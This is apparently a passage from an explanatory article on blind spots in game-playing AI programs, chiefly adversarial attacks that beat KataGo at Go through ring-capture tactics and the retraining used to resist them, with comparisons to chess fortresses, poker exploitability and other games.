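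AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol is harder to classify. In March 2016, the program from Google's DeepMind beat Lee, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Lee won the fourth game, in which his move 78 was a surprising wedge in the centre. DeepMind said that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. A search guided by the policy network spends little computation on such a move. Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, said that AlphaGo went wrong at move 79, when its value network still gave it about a 70 percent chance of winning. The estimate fell sharply only around move 87.

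AlphaGo therefore misjudged that position for several moves, but a single game can't establish a blind spot. Lee found one strong move in one complicated fight. Nobody showed that AlphaGo would make the same mistake across a class of positions, as Pelrine later showed for KataGo in positions with rings.

### Does the pattern predict new blind spots?

With rings, gifts and two-headed dragons, a shortcut gives the right answer in nearly every training game but fails in a rare exception. The pattern fits another example from Wu's Go Magic interview, a centuries-old problem in which one side has more than a dozen stones that the opponent could capture in one move. Capturing them at the wrong moment loses a larger fight. Wu says that normally trained programs are hopeless at this problem, presumably because a group with one liberty left can almost always just be captured. After a week of training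 on this position alone, KataGo was finding new moves in it.

Ladders are common, so rarity can't explain why programs misjudge them, and the Flying Dagger seems to be difficult mainly because it demands a series of precise moves. Programs can therefore fail because a position is a rare exception, because it requires a long calculation, or both. Rings present both problems, since they are rare and the decisive moves can come well before the capture.

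Rarity in training suggests where to look for new blind spots, but it is too broad to predict which positions a program will misjudge, because Go has an enormous number of rare shapes and programs handle many of them well. In mirror Go, for example, one player copies the other's moves on the opposite side of the board. Programs rarely meet this strategy in training, yet it beats them only occasionally. The game is long enough that the program usually finds a good move that also breaks the symmetry, even if it has no plan against copying.

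The explanations for why programs misjudge rings and gifts also came after the errors were discovered. Wang and colleagues did not know that Go programs misjudged rings until their adversary learned to build them.

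## Can deeper search or more training remove the gaps?

Users can respond to a known blind spot by giving the program more visits per move, which may let it detect the danger in time, and developers can train it on the positions it misjudges. Both remedies have reduced KataGo's errors with rings, but neither has been shown to eliminate them.

### How a search chooses what to examine

A search can correct a wrong evaluation only if it reaches the moves that expose the error. At each position in the tree, programs like KataGo follow the move with the highest value of

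Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average evaluation of the positions examined so far after that move, P is the probability that the policy network gives it, n is the number of visits it has had, and N is the number of visits to all the moves in that position. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours neglected moves.

Suppose Black is considering a plan and White has a reply that refutes it. The policy network gives this reply a probability of 0.0001, and the search rates it 0.2 below White's best-looking reply. On the scale from −1 to +1, that is a difference of ten percentage points in the chance of winning. Before the first visit, n is 0, so with c = 1 the search tries the refutation only when

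0.0001 × √N = 0.2

which gives √N = 2,000 and N = 4,000,000. (The favourite has a bonus too, but it has had nearly all the visits by then, so its bonus is negligible.)

The gap of 0.2 is realistic. A move with no visits has no average, so the version of KataGo described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* assigns it a value up to 0.2 below the average for the position. That version uses c = 1.1, which lowers the answer to 3.3 million. In the settings that Tseng and colleagues list for their later experiments, c also grows with the length of the search, so the program tries neglected moves sooner.

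All these visits have to go to the position where White can play the refutation, so if Black's plan receives only a tenth of the search, the whole search needs 40 million visits. A single visit to the refutation may also achieve little. If the network's evaluation of the resulting position is also wrong, and the gap stays at 0.2, the second visit comes at N = 16 million and the tenth at 400 million. By contrast, a move with a probability of 0.01 gets its first visit after only 400 visits to the position. Search is therefore good at correcting mistakes about moves that the policy network rates as plausible, but very slow when the network gives a move almost no probability.

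During training, KataGo adds random noise to the policy network's probabilities for the current move, so the search sometimes tries moves it would normally ignore. David Wu noticed that a good move found this way could get a poor first evaluation and never be examined again. He therefore guaranteed at least √(2PN) visits to every move the search has tried, where P is the move's probability and N is the number of visits in the search. A move with P = 0.01 in a search of 800 visits gets at least four. The guarantee applies only to moves from the current position, not to replies further down the tree.

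### Horizons, traps and pathological trees

Early chess programs typically looked a fixed number of moves ahead. If such a program was about to lose its queen by force, it might first sacrifice a pawn or two with threats that the opponent had to answer. Each threat delayed the loss of the queen, and once the loss fell beyond the end of the search, the program rated the queen as safe. This is called the horizon effect. KataGo's search has no fixed depth, but a long enough sequence can still extend beyond the part of the tree it examines. The adversary of Wang and colleagues benefited from this by learning to set traps that take more moves to close.

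Some failures that disappear with more search have causes other than the horizon effect. In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research on KataGo's defences, Wu argues that the gift attack works because the network misjudges a short losing sequence, not because the sequence runs past the search horizon.

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman studied short sequences of this kind in 2010. They called a position a search trap if one of the available moves gives the opponent a forced win within a few moves. They found that such traps are surprisingly common in chess, even in grandmaster games, but unlikely in Go. A search that tries every move to a fixed depth finds all the traps within that depth, but one that concentrates on promising lines can miss them. The attack on KataGo's rings creates this kind of position, which is normally rare in Go, and one careless move soon loses a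 huge group.

Even a search that tries every move can, in theory, do worse by looking further ahead. Dana Nau proved around 1980 that this happens in a class of artificial game trees. To see how, suppose that every position offers two moves, that the true results of different positions are unrelated, and that an evaluator misjudges 10 percent of positions at random. A position is lost if both moves lose. A program that looks one move ahead recognises this only if it judges both resulting positions correctly, so it is wrong about 19 percent of lost positions. It does better in won positions, but not by enough to compensate. If the player to move is winning in 62 percent of positions at every level, which is the stable proportion for such a tree, the results are:

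| Moves looked ahead | Positions misjudged |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 11.7% |
| 2 | 14.1% |
| 3 | 16.0% |

Real games rarely behave this way. Later research, including Nau's own, found that the effect weakens or disappears when neighbouring positions have similar values, as they usually do in chess and Go. A player who is far ahead generally stays ahead after any sensible move. Positions also tend to become easier to evaluate as fights are resolved, and some lines reach the end of the game, where the result is certain.

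Longer searches lowered KataGo's success rate on some of the Go endings that Husna and Müller composed, but nobody has shown that Nau's mechanism was responsible.

### Adding rings to KataGo's training

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games from handwritten positions based on the cyclic adversary's strategy. He later added positions that online players had found. These games have the usual rules and goal, but they give the network many more examples in which the result depends on whether a ring of stones survives.

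The network improved first in positions only a few moves before the capture. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread started by the user RobertJasiek, Wu explained that the learning would need time to "propagate backward" to earlier positions. Once the network evaluates the late positions correctly, a search from a slightly earlier one can reach them and find better moves. The resulting games then provide better training data for that earlier position, and the process repeats from positions further back. Until the learning has spread back far enough, an attacker can still win by making the capture inevitable many moves in advance.

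The original adversary, which had won 97 percent of its games, eventually won none against the retrained KataGo. But Wang and colleagues trained it further against KataGo's network from May 2023, and it then won 47 percent when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. Tseng and colleagues continued the training against networks up to December 2023, when KataGo had trained on rings for a year, and their adversary won 65 percent at 4,096 visits. It built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, which the researchers took as a sign that KataGo's training had left fewer attacks that worked.

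In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack and from the gift attack. Against the network of May 2024, the cyclic adversary's win rate fell from 65 to 3 percent, and the gift adversary's fell from 91 percent to zero in 200 games with 512 visits. The researchers then trained another cyclic adversary, which builds larger, more elongated rings. It won 75 percent of its games against the new network at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536. Starting from the adversary of 2023, the extra training took 293 V100 GPU-days. Including all the earlier training, the total was 9 percent of the compute used to train KataGo's network. The researchers stopped while the adversary was still improving, because games against longer searches were taking more and more compute.

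People can learn these attacks too. *Positional adversarial training* reports that Kellin Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy the attack with the fixed inner shape and beat the December 2023 network playing with 512 visits. In the game he won, he threatened to capture other stones just when KataGo had its last chance to save the ring. The attack with larger rings was much easier. After two failures, he used it to beat the same network playing with 4,096 visits.

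### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's training positions cover only attacks that someone has already discovered. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the discovery by training KataGo and an adversary in turn. They started with the original adversary and the KataGo network of June 2022. In each of nine rounds, they first trained KataGo until its results stopped improving, with 18 percent of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Then they trained the adversary against the new KataGo.

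At 256 visits, each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95 percent of its games against the adversary it had trained on, and it usually kept its resistance to earlier adversaries. But it rarely reached 100 percent, and it remained vulnerable when it searched very little. The ninth adversary, which no later version of KataGo trained against, won 59 percent of its games against the ninth KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. Training this adversary took 26 percent as much computation as training that version of KataGo.

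All nine adversaries attacked rings. They differed in the size and position of the ring, whether it contained an eye, and especially in the adversary's own group inside it, which was sometimes small, sometimes very large, and in some rounds involved ko fights. The researchers think these differences hardly matter to people, and that a player who knew how to beat one adversary could almost certainly beat them all. KataGo, however, had to learn the variations more or less separately.

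The researchers also tested the final KataGo against an attacker that had not taken part in the nine rounds. They took an early version of the original adversary, from before it had learned to attack rings, and trained it against the final KataGo. The adversary still discovered a cyclic attack. They named it the atari adversary because it leaves many of its stones in atari, where KataGo could capture them on the next move.

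This adversary lures KataGo into building a ring that includes bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across a one-space gap. It is normally a reliable connection, because if the opponent plays one of the two points in the gap, the owner plays the other. At the end of the attack, the adversary threatens to cut one of these joints. KataGo makes the usual connecting move, which removes one of the ring's last liberties, and the adversary captures the ring. KataGo could save the ring by instead capturing one of the adversary's stones in atari.

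The atari adversary was trained with less than 5 percent as much computation as the final KataGo. It won 81 percent of its games against KataGo at 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096 visits. Another new adversary, which passes on its first few turns and then builds up a cyclic attack, won 91 percent at 512 visits and 5 percent at 4,096.

Those low figures do not show that the final KataGo is safe at 4,096 visits, since the ninth adversary beats it more often than not. It is also hard to tell when an attacker has reached its limit. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked even against long searches.

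The experiment was also a limited test of the method. The adversaries of rounds five, six and eight did poorly, and none of them trained against a KataGo with more than 64 visits, so the next KataGo had less to learn from them. The attacker also had the last turn, which is realistic for a program that anyone can download and train against, but leaves open whether many more rounds would eventually leave no new attacks to find. The defence also made KataGo slightly weaker in ordinary play. The final version was about 107 rating points below the network it started from, though still clearly superhuman.

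### How much extra search helps

The same attacks show how much KataGo gains from searching longer. The last column of the table gives the average gain in Elo points per doubling of visits, calculated from the change in the adversary's win rate.

| Attack | KataGo version | Adversary's wins, shorter search | Adversary's wins, longer search | KataGo's gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed inner shape | December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 | 70 points |
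| Larger rings | May 2024 | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 37 |
| Ninth adversary | After nine rounds | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 30 |
| Atari | After nine rounds | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 268 |
| Early passes | After nine rounds | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | 304 |

According to KataGo's training site, doubling the program's speed adds an estimated 150 to 250 points, roughly. Extra search therefore helps KataGo far less against the first three attacks than against ordinary opponents. The comparison is rough, because the site's rating games use only several hundred playouts per move and the benefit of each doubling shrinks in longer searches. Tseng and colleagues compared more directly by measuring how quickly each version of KataGo improves, as it searches more, against a copy of itself with a fixed number of visits. They also found that KataGo needs more extra search to overcome the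 strongest adversaries than to overcome itself.

If the gain of 30 points per doubling continued, the final KataGo would need about two trillion visits per move to hold the ninth adversary to a 1 percent win rate. A home computer needs an hour or more for every ten million visits, so a single move would take it over twenty years. Two measurements are too few for a reliable forecast, but they suggest that search alone is not a practical remedy for this attack, just as ten million visits per move was not a practical remedy for the original one.

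A user who can run a few thousand visits per move is fairly safe from both the atari attack and the one with early passes. These adversaries used 600 visits themselves when they beat KataGo at 512, but their wins did not depend only on that search. When the researchers removed the adversaries' search altogether, these two and the gift adversary still won between 13 and 29 percent of their games. When the adversaries had 64 visits, they won between 55 and 91 percent.

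### Can training cover every variation?

Further ordinary training may make the problem worse. Tseng and colleagues tracked a small convolutional network and their transformer through self-play training that included no special ring positions. Both became stronger in normal play but more vulnerable to the original cyclic adversary. The vulnerability appeared early and showed no sign of declining.

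Training on attacks is more promising because defending against an attack takes much less compute than finding one. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In the fourth round, the defence took eight GPU-days and the next attack took 1,195. The researchers conclude that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, and that the obstacle is the time needed to find them. A faster way of finding attacks would let developers train against many more, but it would help attackers too.

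The new attacks generally took more effort to find than the original one, at least those that work against long searches. KataGo also learned to resist the attack with the fixed inner shape sooner than it had learned to resist the original. We would expect both results if training were gradually closing the gaps, but they don't guarantee that attacks will eventually run out.

Some methods remain untried on this problem. One is to train a program against a population of different opponents instead of copies of itself. In PSRO, each new player learns to beat a mixture of the existing ones and then joins the population. In rock-paper-scissors, a population of players who only choose rock would gain one who chooses paper, then one who chooses scissors, and the best reply to all three would be to mix them. Applied to Go, this might produce players that specialise in attacking rings, without anyone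 having to discover the idea first. Another method is to let the program keep learning while people attack it, so that attackers no longer face a fixed opponent.

Wu is more doubtful that adding examples can solve the problem completely. In the interview with Go Magic, he says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". Fights around rings differ in too many ways for the examples to cover. Their eyes, liberties and inner groups vary, and in the discussion below *Beyond the Board*, he adds that the rings also vary in size and that a fight can involve a ko or even another ring inside the first. An adversary usually stops searching once it finds one or two combinations that work, so the attacks found so far may be a small sample of those that exist.

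If ring fights differed in just ten ways, with three possibilities for each, there would be 59,049 (3^10) combinations. KataGo's volunteers have recently generated about 400,000 training games a week. If 0.3 percent of these started from rings, that would be about 1,200 games a week, and covering each combination once would take nearly a year. A network wouldn't need to see every combination if it could generalise from one to another, as people do, but the results of the nine rounds suggest that KataGo's networks do this only partially.

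Smaller boards have fewer variations to cover. The adversaries' characteristic attacks worked only on boards of at least 11×11, and Wu regards 8×8 Go as tentatively solved, though without a rigorous proof. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page describes a special 9×9 network trained for a few months on a wide range of positions, including many that the main networks had misjudged. Wu told Go Magic that this helped a lot, but that many side variations still had questionable evaluations. The network also lost the ability to play on other board sizes.

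A program can reasonably be held to a lower standard than perfect play. Tseng and colleagues propose calling a program "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill could not take over at any point in its games and consistently get a substantially better result. An all-knowing observer chooses when the person takes over, but the person may not use hindsight. None of the defended programs meets this standard. In the cyclic attacks, an amateur could take over and save the ring almost every time, usually by capturing the adversary's inner group first.

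### KataGo's networks in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has changed since these experiments. According to its training site, a larger type of convolutional network joined the main training run in May 2024, and an even larger one followed in April 2026. According to the release notes, version 1.16.5 included experimental code for training transformers, but the playing program could not yet use them. Version 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, was the first official release to support transformers, which are described on the training site as stronger and more efficient than all earlier networks. The first transformers joined the main run in late August and soon began to supply its self-play games. The site now lists one of them as the strongest network with a reliable rating. In September, the developers reported training problems that probably still hold the transformers back.

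None of this shows how well the new networks judge rings. The site's announcements do not mention rings, and its ratings come from games between KataGo networks, which have little to gain from building or attacking them. The *Extra Networks* page warns that another network, optimised for matches against superhuman opponents, may be fragile in unfamiliar situations. A transformer design does not guarantee better judgement, since the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained in 2024 also misjudged rings. KataGo's transformers are much stronger and come from a project that has trained on ring positions for years, so they may do better.

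No attack on KataGo's 2025 or 2026 networks appears to have been published. That could mean the networks are harder to beat, or that nobody has made a serious attempt. The May 2024 network almost never lost to the attacks in its training data, but researchers still beat it by training a new adversary against it.

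## Do programs for other games have blind spots too?

Programs for chess, poker and some video games also make systematic errors. Games differ in how much an opponent can gain from those errors and in how much effort people have put into finding them.

### Fortresses in chess

A fortress is a position in which one side is far behind in material but cannot lose, because the other side cannot break through. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) tested programs on a famous example by the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose. In the diagram, capital letters are White's pieces and small letters are Black's (K for king, Q queen, R rook, B bishop, P pawn). The top and bottom rows of the board are empty, and it is White's turn.

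| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | p | | | | | | | |
| **6** | k | p | P | | | | | |
| **5** | q | r | p | | b | | | |
| **4** | r | p | P | | | b | | |
| **3** | p | P | | | | | b | |
| **2** | P | | | | K | | | |

By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine pawns, a rook five and a bishop three, Black is ahead by 29 pawns. But Black's queen and rooks cannot move because Black's own pieces block them. Black's pawns cannot move either, and White's pawn on c6 guards the only empty square next to Black's king. Only the three bishops are free to move, and they can never leave the dark squares, so they cannot attack White's king and pawns, which stand on light ones. White can therefore move the king between light squares until fifty moves have passed without a capture or a pawn move, which makes the game a draw. White loses only by disturbing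 the blockade, for instance by capturing a rook.

This argument proves the draw without an endgame tablebase, so fortresses are a good test of evaluations. ChessBase's *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)* reports that programs rate Penrose's position as lost for White but still hold the draw, so the wrong evaluation doesn't change the result. In another position from the article, White can draw only by giving up a bishop and then pushing one pawn after another with check until the board is blocked. Programs chose a different plan and lost.

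Zahavy and colleagues also tried variations of Penrose's position on a web version of Stockfish. With only one of Black's three bishops on the board, Stockfish correctly evaluated the position as a draw. With two, it did not, although the blockade was the same. When the queen was replaced with a third rook, Stockfish was again right with one bishop and wrong with two or three. The researchers suggest that the program misjudges the position once the material advantage passes some threshold. They did not use Stockfish at full strength, but such a clear pattern of errors across deliberately built positions is good evidence of a blind spot.

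The likely cause resembles the explanation for KataGo's errors with rings. A large material advantage nearly always wins, so a program that relies on it is rarely wrong. When it is wrong, search is slow to correct the error, because Black keeps the extra pieces in every sensible line and the draw under the fifty-move rule may be a hundred turns away.

### A team of AlphaZero players

Zahavy and colleagues tested whether a varied group of players would handle such positions better than a single player. They assembled 53 fortresses, blocked positions and variations on them, and checked whether AlphaZero's evaluation after a search was close to the true value. A lightly trained AlphaZero, running a million simulations per position, was right in 3.64 percent of cases. In Penrose's position, its value network predicted a win for White, and the search changed this to a loss.

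The researchers then started half of the training games from puzzle positions, without giving AlphaZero the solutions. Its score rose to 96 percent, then to 100 percent after further changes to the training, which included starting some games with the fifty-move count already well advanced so that the draw was closer. AlphaZero's design therefore does not prevent it from evaluating these fortresses correctly.

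However, its learning was narrow. When the researchers trained it on 36 of the positions and tested it on 17 others chosen at random, it evaluated 88 percent of them correctly. When the 17 test positions were Penrose's original and all its variations, it evaluated 12 percent correctly. Similarly, training KataGo on known ring attacks only partially protected it against new ones.

The researchers built the team by training ten players within one network, with an extra input indicating which player was choosing the move. Nine earned a bonus for placing their pieces differently from their most similar teammate, and the tenth trained only to win. Each player searched a puzzle separately, and a fixed rule then picked one of their answers by comparing the search results, without access to the solution. The table compares fully trained players, using 100 million simulations per position, with Stockfish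 15, which had 20 minutes per move.

| Puzzles | AlphaZero alone | Team's chosen answer | At least one team member | Stockfish 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 chosen to trick programs | 30% | 42% | 53% | 51% |
| 53 fortresses and blocked positions | 45% | 50% | 55% | 57% |
| 200 collected by computer-chess enthusiasts | 66% | 78% | 84% | 88% |

A team gets more attempts at a puzzle than a single player, which would help even if its members were identical. To account for this, the researchers gave their best player several separate searches on another set of puzzles, and the varied team still solved more. The team was also about 50 rating points stronger than AlphaZero in matches when the researchers used earlier results to choose its best player for each opening.

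On the fortresses, though, the player trained only to win did as well alone as the team did with its chosen answers. About 45 percent of these positions were misjudged by all ten players. Variety reduced the errors, but the whole team still shared many of them.

### Stockfish and Leela now

A post on the site of Leela Chess Zero (2018) describes fortresses as the worst weakness of early chess programs. Fortresses still cause trouble in games between the strongest programs. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a tournament game in which Leela escaped from a lost position by building a fortress. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and gave its own side an advantage of +7, which would normally mean an easy win. Its evaluation stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. A transformer network of the type Leela used estimated the chance of a draw at 76 percent.

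*Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) reports a similar game from April 2025. Stockfish rated its position as essentially a certain win, but Leela sacrificed its queen to set up a fortress and drew after 132 moves. Stockfish still won the match.

Leela is not reliable in such positions either. *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, an undated forum essay, claims that Leela does no better than Stockfish on the kind of blocked positions it discusses. *The bleeding edge Stockfish seems to have a tactical improvement* (Martan, March 2026) describes how both programs handled a composed position in which White can draw. Both quickly found the right first move, but Leela's evaluation showed a draw only from the tenth move of the solution, and a development version of Stockfish showed one only from the eighth.

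In January 2026, the developers of Stockfish announced that version 18 evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions", partly because it now adjusts its evaluations using patterns found during the search. They gave no test results to support this. When they announced Stockfish 19 later that year, they did not mention fortresses, but they said they had used a Leela network to re-evaluate all of its training positions. Stockfish may therefore now share more of Leela's errors as well as its strengths.

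Developers have had little incentive to solve the problem completely. According to the discussion of the forum essay, every change to Stockfish has to pass a series of self-play games, and fortress detection has not added enough strength to justify the extra code. Crystal, a version of Stockfish with such code, correctly evaluated 54 percent of the 53 fortresses and blocked positions with two minutes per move, compared with 42 percent for Stockfish 15. With 20 minutes per move, the difference almost disappeared.

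### Can an opponent use this to win?

A chess program that mistakes a fortress for a win usually loses half a point at most, because the game is still a draw. To win, an opponent has to provoke the program into damaging its own position while it tries to avoid the draw. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura did this in 2008 against Rybka, the top program of the time. He blocked the position and offered sacrifices, and Rybka pressed too hard and lost. Zahavy and colleagues note that such successes have become rarer as programs have improved, and that Nakamura only drew when he used similar tactics in a more recent game against a program called Mittens.

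Nobody appears to have published a repeatable way to beat the current versions of Stockfish or Leela. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) includes computer-generated positions that take Stockfish a long time to solve, but that doesn't mean Stockfish gets them wrong. The chess attack by Timbers and colleagues worked only against an early version of their AlphaZero copy. In an online discussion that the user xutw21 started about the attack on KataGo, a commenter who appears to be one of the researchers wrote that they planned to try Leela next, but no result seems to have followed.

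### Measuring the weaknesses of poker programs

Poker players cannot see each other's cards, so the best action depends on how the opponent would play every hand they might hold. A good player must also randomise, because an opponent could otherwise infer the hidden cards from the betting. The standard for perfect play between two players is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by switching alone. Each of these strategies has an exploitability of zero.

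Researchers cannot calculate exploitability exactly for heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling therefore introduced an approximate attack, local best response, in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016). The attacker knows how often the program would fold, call or raise with each possible hand, but not which hand it holds. After each action by the program, the attacker updates the probability of each hand. It then considers a few options, such as folding, calling or betting, and estimates the value of each by assuming that neither player will raise again.

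Suppose the pot contains P chips and the attacker considers betting b. The program folds with probability f, and the attacker wins with probability w if the program calls. On average, the bet then earns

f × P + (1 − f) × (w × (P + b) − (1 − w) × b)

With P = 100, b = 100, f = 0.6 and w = 0.2, this is 60 + 0.4 × (40 − 80) = 44 chips. If the attacker would win 30 percent of the time without further betting, not betting earns only 30 chips. The attacker can tell that bluffing is better because it knows how many of its possible hands the program would fold. A perfect attacker would also plan for later betting, so the winnings from this method are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

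Lisý and Bowling found that the poker programs they tested, including those that came second and third in a major 2016 competition, were substantially more exploitable than a player who folds every hand. That player alternately loses forced bets of half a big blind and one big blind, for an average loss of 0.75 big blinds per hand. The programs that grouped similar hands together lost more than three big blinds per hand against their worst-case opponent.

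Grouping hands makes the calculations manageable, but the program plays different hands as if they were the same. Many programs also plan for only a few bet sizes and have to treat any other bet as one of these. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) attributes the weaknesses mainly to this treatment of bets. Programs that didn't group hands were less exploitable, but they could plan for even fewer bet sizes, which created another weakness. These errors are systematic and very costly, yet the programs had done well against one another in competition.

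The results were very different in heads-up limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes. In 2015, Bowling and colleagues computed a strategy for the whole game without grouping any hands. The game is small enough to calculate the strategy's exploitability exactly, and it was less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand. That is less than 1/750 of what a player who always folds loses, and too little for an opponent to detect reliably in a lifetime of play. Their method plays the game against itself repeatedly and records how much better each alternative would have done at every decision. It then favours the alternatives that would have done better. Because each decision has its own record, an error in one does not spread to similar hands.

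### StarCraft, Dota and simulated football

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and see only part of the map. In January 2019, the professional player Grzegorz Komincz beat an early version in a live game. He repeatedly threatened its base with a small force, and AlphaStar kept sending its much larger army back and forth in response.

For the version that reached Grandmaster level later that year, DeepMind trained additional programs called exploiters. Some were trained only to beat the current main programs, which then trained against them. An exploiter plays the same role as the adversary that beat KataGo, but during training, when the main program can still learn from its losses. AlphaStar's rank does not show that this removed every weakness, because it played anonymously on the public server and its opponents had no chance to study its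 habits.

OpenAI Five, which plays the team game Dota 2, faced opponents who knew they were playing a program. After beating the reigning world champions in April 2019, it played 7,257 competitive games against the public and lost 42 of them to 29 different teams. Some teams therefore won more than once, either because they had found a repeatable plan or because they were very strong; the repeat wins may reflect either. The evidence of a blind spot is clearer for OpenAI's earlier one-on-one Dota program, which the public played in 2017. Players learned to lead a growing crowd of computer-controlled soldiers around the map while their own side's soldiers destroyed the program's tower.

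In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) used a method called MADRID to search for weak spots in TiZero, a leading program for a simulated football game. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 areas by where the ball starts. It repeatedly makes small changes to a starting situation and measures TiZero's regret, which is how much better a reference program does in the same situation. For each area and reference program, it keeps the situations with the highest regret.

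If a reference program consistently does better than TiZero in the same situation, TiZero's play there cannot be optimal, so this comparison replaces the missing oracle. The search found varied situations that TiZero handled poorly, including some involving the offside rule. But MADRID sets the starting positions of the players and the ball, so its results do not show that an opponent could create these situations from kick-off.

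### Stratego, Fog of War chess and Diplomacy

In Stratego, two players secretly arrange their pieces and try to capture each other's flag. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, which learns by self-play, without search, and aims for an approximate Nash equilibrium. It ranked third among players on Gravon, an online platform. An exact equilibrium would leave nothing to exploit, but Stratego is too large for anyone to calculate how close DeepNash came. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an estimate of 10^535 possible states. Stronger Stratego programs have appeared since, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of how exploitable any of them is.

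Fog of War chess uses ordinary chess pieces, but players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the enemy king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, the first superhuman program for this game. Obscuro keeps a list of every position that fits what it has seen, often hundreds of thousands. On each turn, it samples at most a few hundred of these positions, builds a tree of continuations from them and computes an approximate equilibrium.

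Obscuro won 97 of 100 games against players of varying skill and 16 of 20 against the top-ranked human. The losses don't prove that it made mistakes. In a game with hidden information, even a perfect player sometimes loses to a random one, for example by failing to guard against an attack on the king that it cannot see. (Obscuro won all 1,000 of its games against a random player.)

There are two reasons to suspect that a determined attacker could do better than these opponents. Obscuro keeps its calculations manageable by ignoring some positions that matter only through long chains of reasoning about what each player knows about the other's knowledge. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that this is not always sound in theory, though it often works in practice. Obscuro also limits its randomness, choosing among at most three moves and often playing just one. This helped it score 70 percent against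 a version with fewer limits, but Zhang and Sandholm explain that an opponent who knows a player's strategy can easily exploit too little randomness. The top-ranked human had one night between the two halves of the match to study Obscuro's play, far less opportunity than KataGo's adversary had.

A program for Generals.io, another strategy game with hidden information, has had more public exposure. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that it led every weekly ranking during two months on a public server. It also beat the two strongest humans, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18. The first of these players could often beat the program, but the score doesn't show whether they had a repeatable method.

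In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), the top two players from a major tournament looked for weaknesses in programs that play Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances and simultaneous moves. Each expert played against six copies of a program in a version without negotiation. A player as good as the copies would score about 14.3 percent, one seventh of the total. The experts scored 39.1 percent against an older program and 22.5 percent against the paper's new network. When the network also used search, their score fell to 5.7 percent. The experts played only 35 games against each program, but search clearly made it harder for them to find and use weaknesses.

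### Where the known gaps are small, and where nobody has looked

The solution to limit hold'em has the smallest known weaknesses because it covers every decision and researchers could calculate its exploitability. Programs for no-limit poker can also aim for an equilibrium, but they had to simplify the game first, and the simplifications left large gaps.

Chess programs have some protection that Go programs lack, because a misjudged position can still end in a draw, whereas one captured ring in Go can turn a nearly certain win into a loss. Chess may also be less prone to loops in which a weak specialist beats a strong player. Zahavy and colleagues found that elaborate ways of choosing training opponents brought no substantial gains in chess over simpler ones such as ordinary self-play. They suggest this may be because chess is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats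 C. However, researchers had expected skilled play in Go to be much the same until Wang and colleagues built their adversary.

Search helps in several games, but it doesn't guarantee that a program has no blind spots. Stockfish misjudged fortresses after examining billions of positions. Zhang and Sandholm point out that AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and DeepNash relied on learning alone. If such a program's network misjudges a situation, the program has no search to correct the error during play.

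A program may also have few known blind spots because few people have looked for them. Professionals used KataGo for years without discovering that it misjudged rings, and the no-limit poker programs competed successfully despite weaknesses worth several big blinds per hand to an opponent who could exploit them. In both games, the weaknesses emerged only when researchers built an opponent to exploit a particular program. The lack of such findings for Obscuro or the Generals.io program is therefore weak evidence that they have no blind spots, because their published records consist mainly of matches against people and other programs that were trying to play well.

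The absence of a known winning trick against Stockfish or Leela means more, because chess players have spent decades collecting positions that fool programs, and researchers have checked whether chess programs' evaluations are consistent, as in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). This work has uncovered many wrong evaluations, but searching for those is different from searching for a way to win from the starting position. Nobody appears to have reported an attack on a top chess program that used close to as much computing power as was used against KataGo.

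## What does a 99 percent win rate tell you, and how can it be checked?

Most KataGo users who see a 99 percent win rate for Black in a game record have to decide how far to rely on it without the help of an oracle or a trained adversary.

The value network learned from self-play, so a 99 percent win rate for Black is a forecast that Black would win about 99 of 100 games between players like KataGo. It is not the probability that Black could force a win with perfect play.

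If a program gives Black a 70 percent chance of winning in each of 1,000 positions, and Black goes on to win 700 of the games, the results can't show how many of the positions were theoretically won. Black might have had a theoretical win in all 1,000 and lost 300 of the games through mistakes, or had one in only 700, with both sides playing perfectly from there. The forecast is equally good in both cases. In his interview with Go Magic, David Wu treats the 70 percent figures in KataGo's 9×9 opening book as a sign of uncertainty, since the evaluation of a solved position would be exact.

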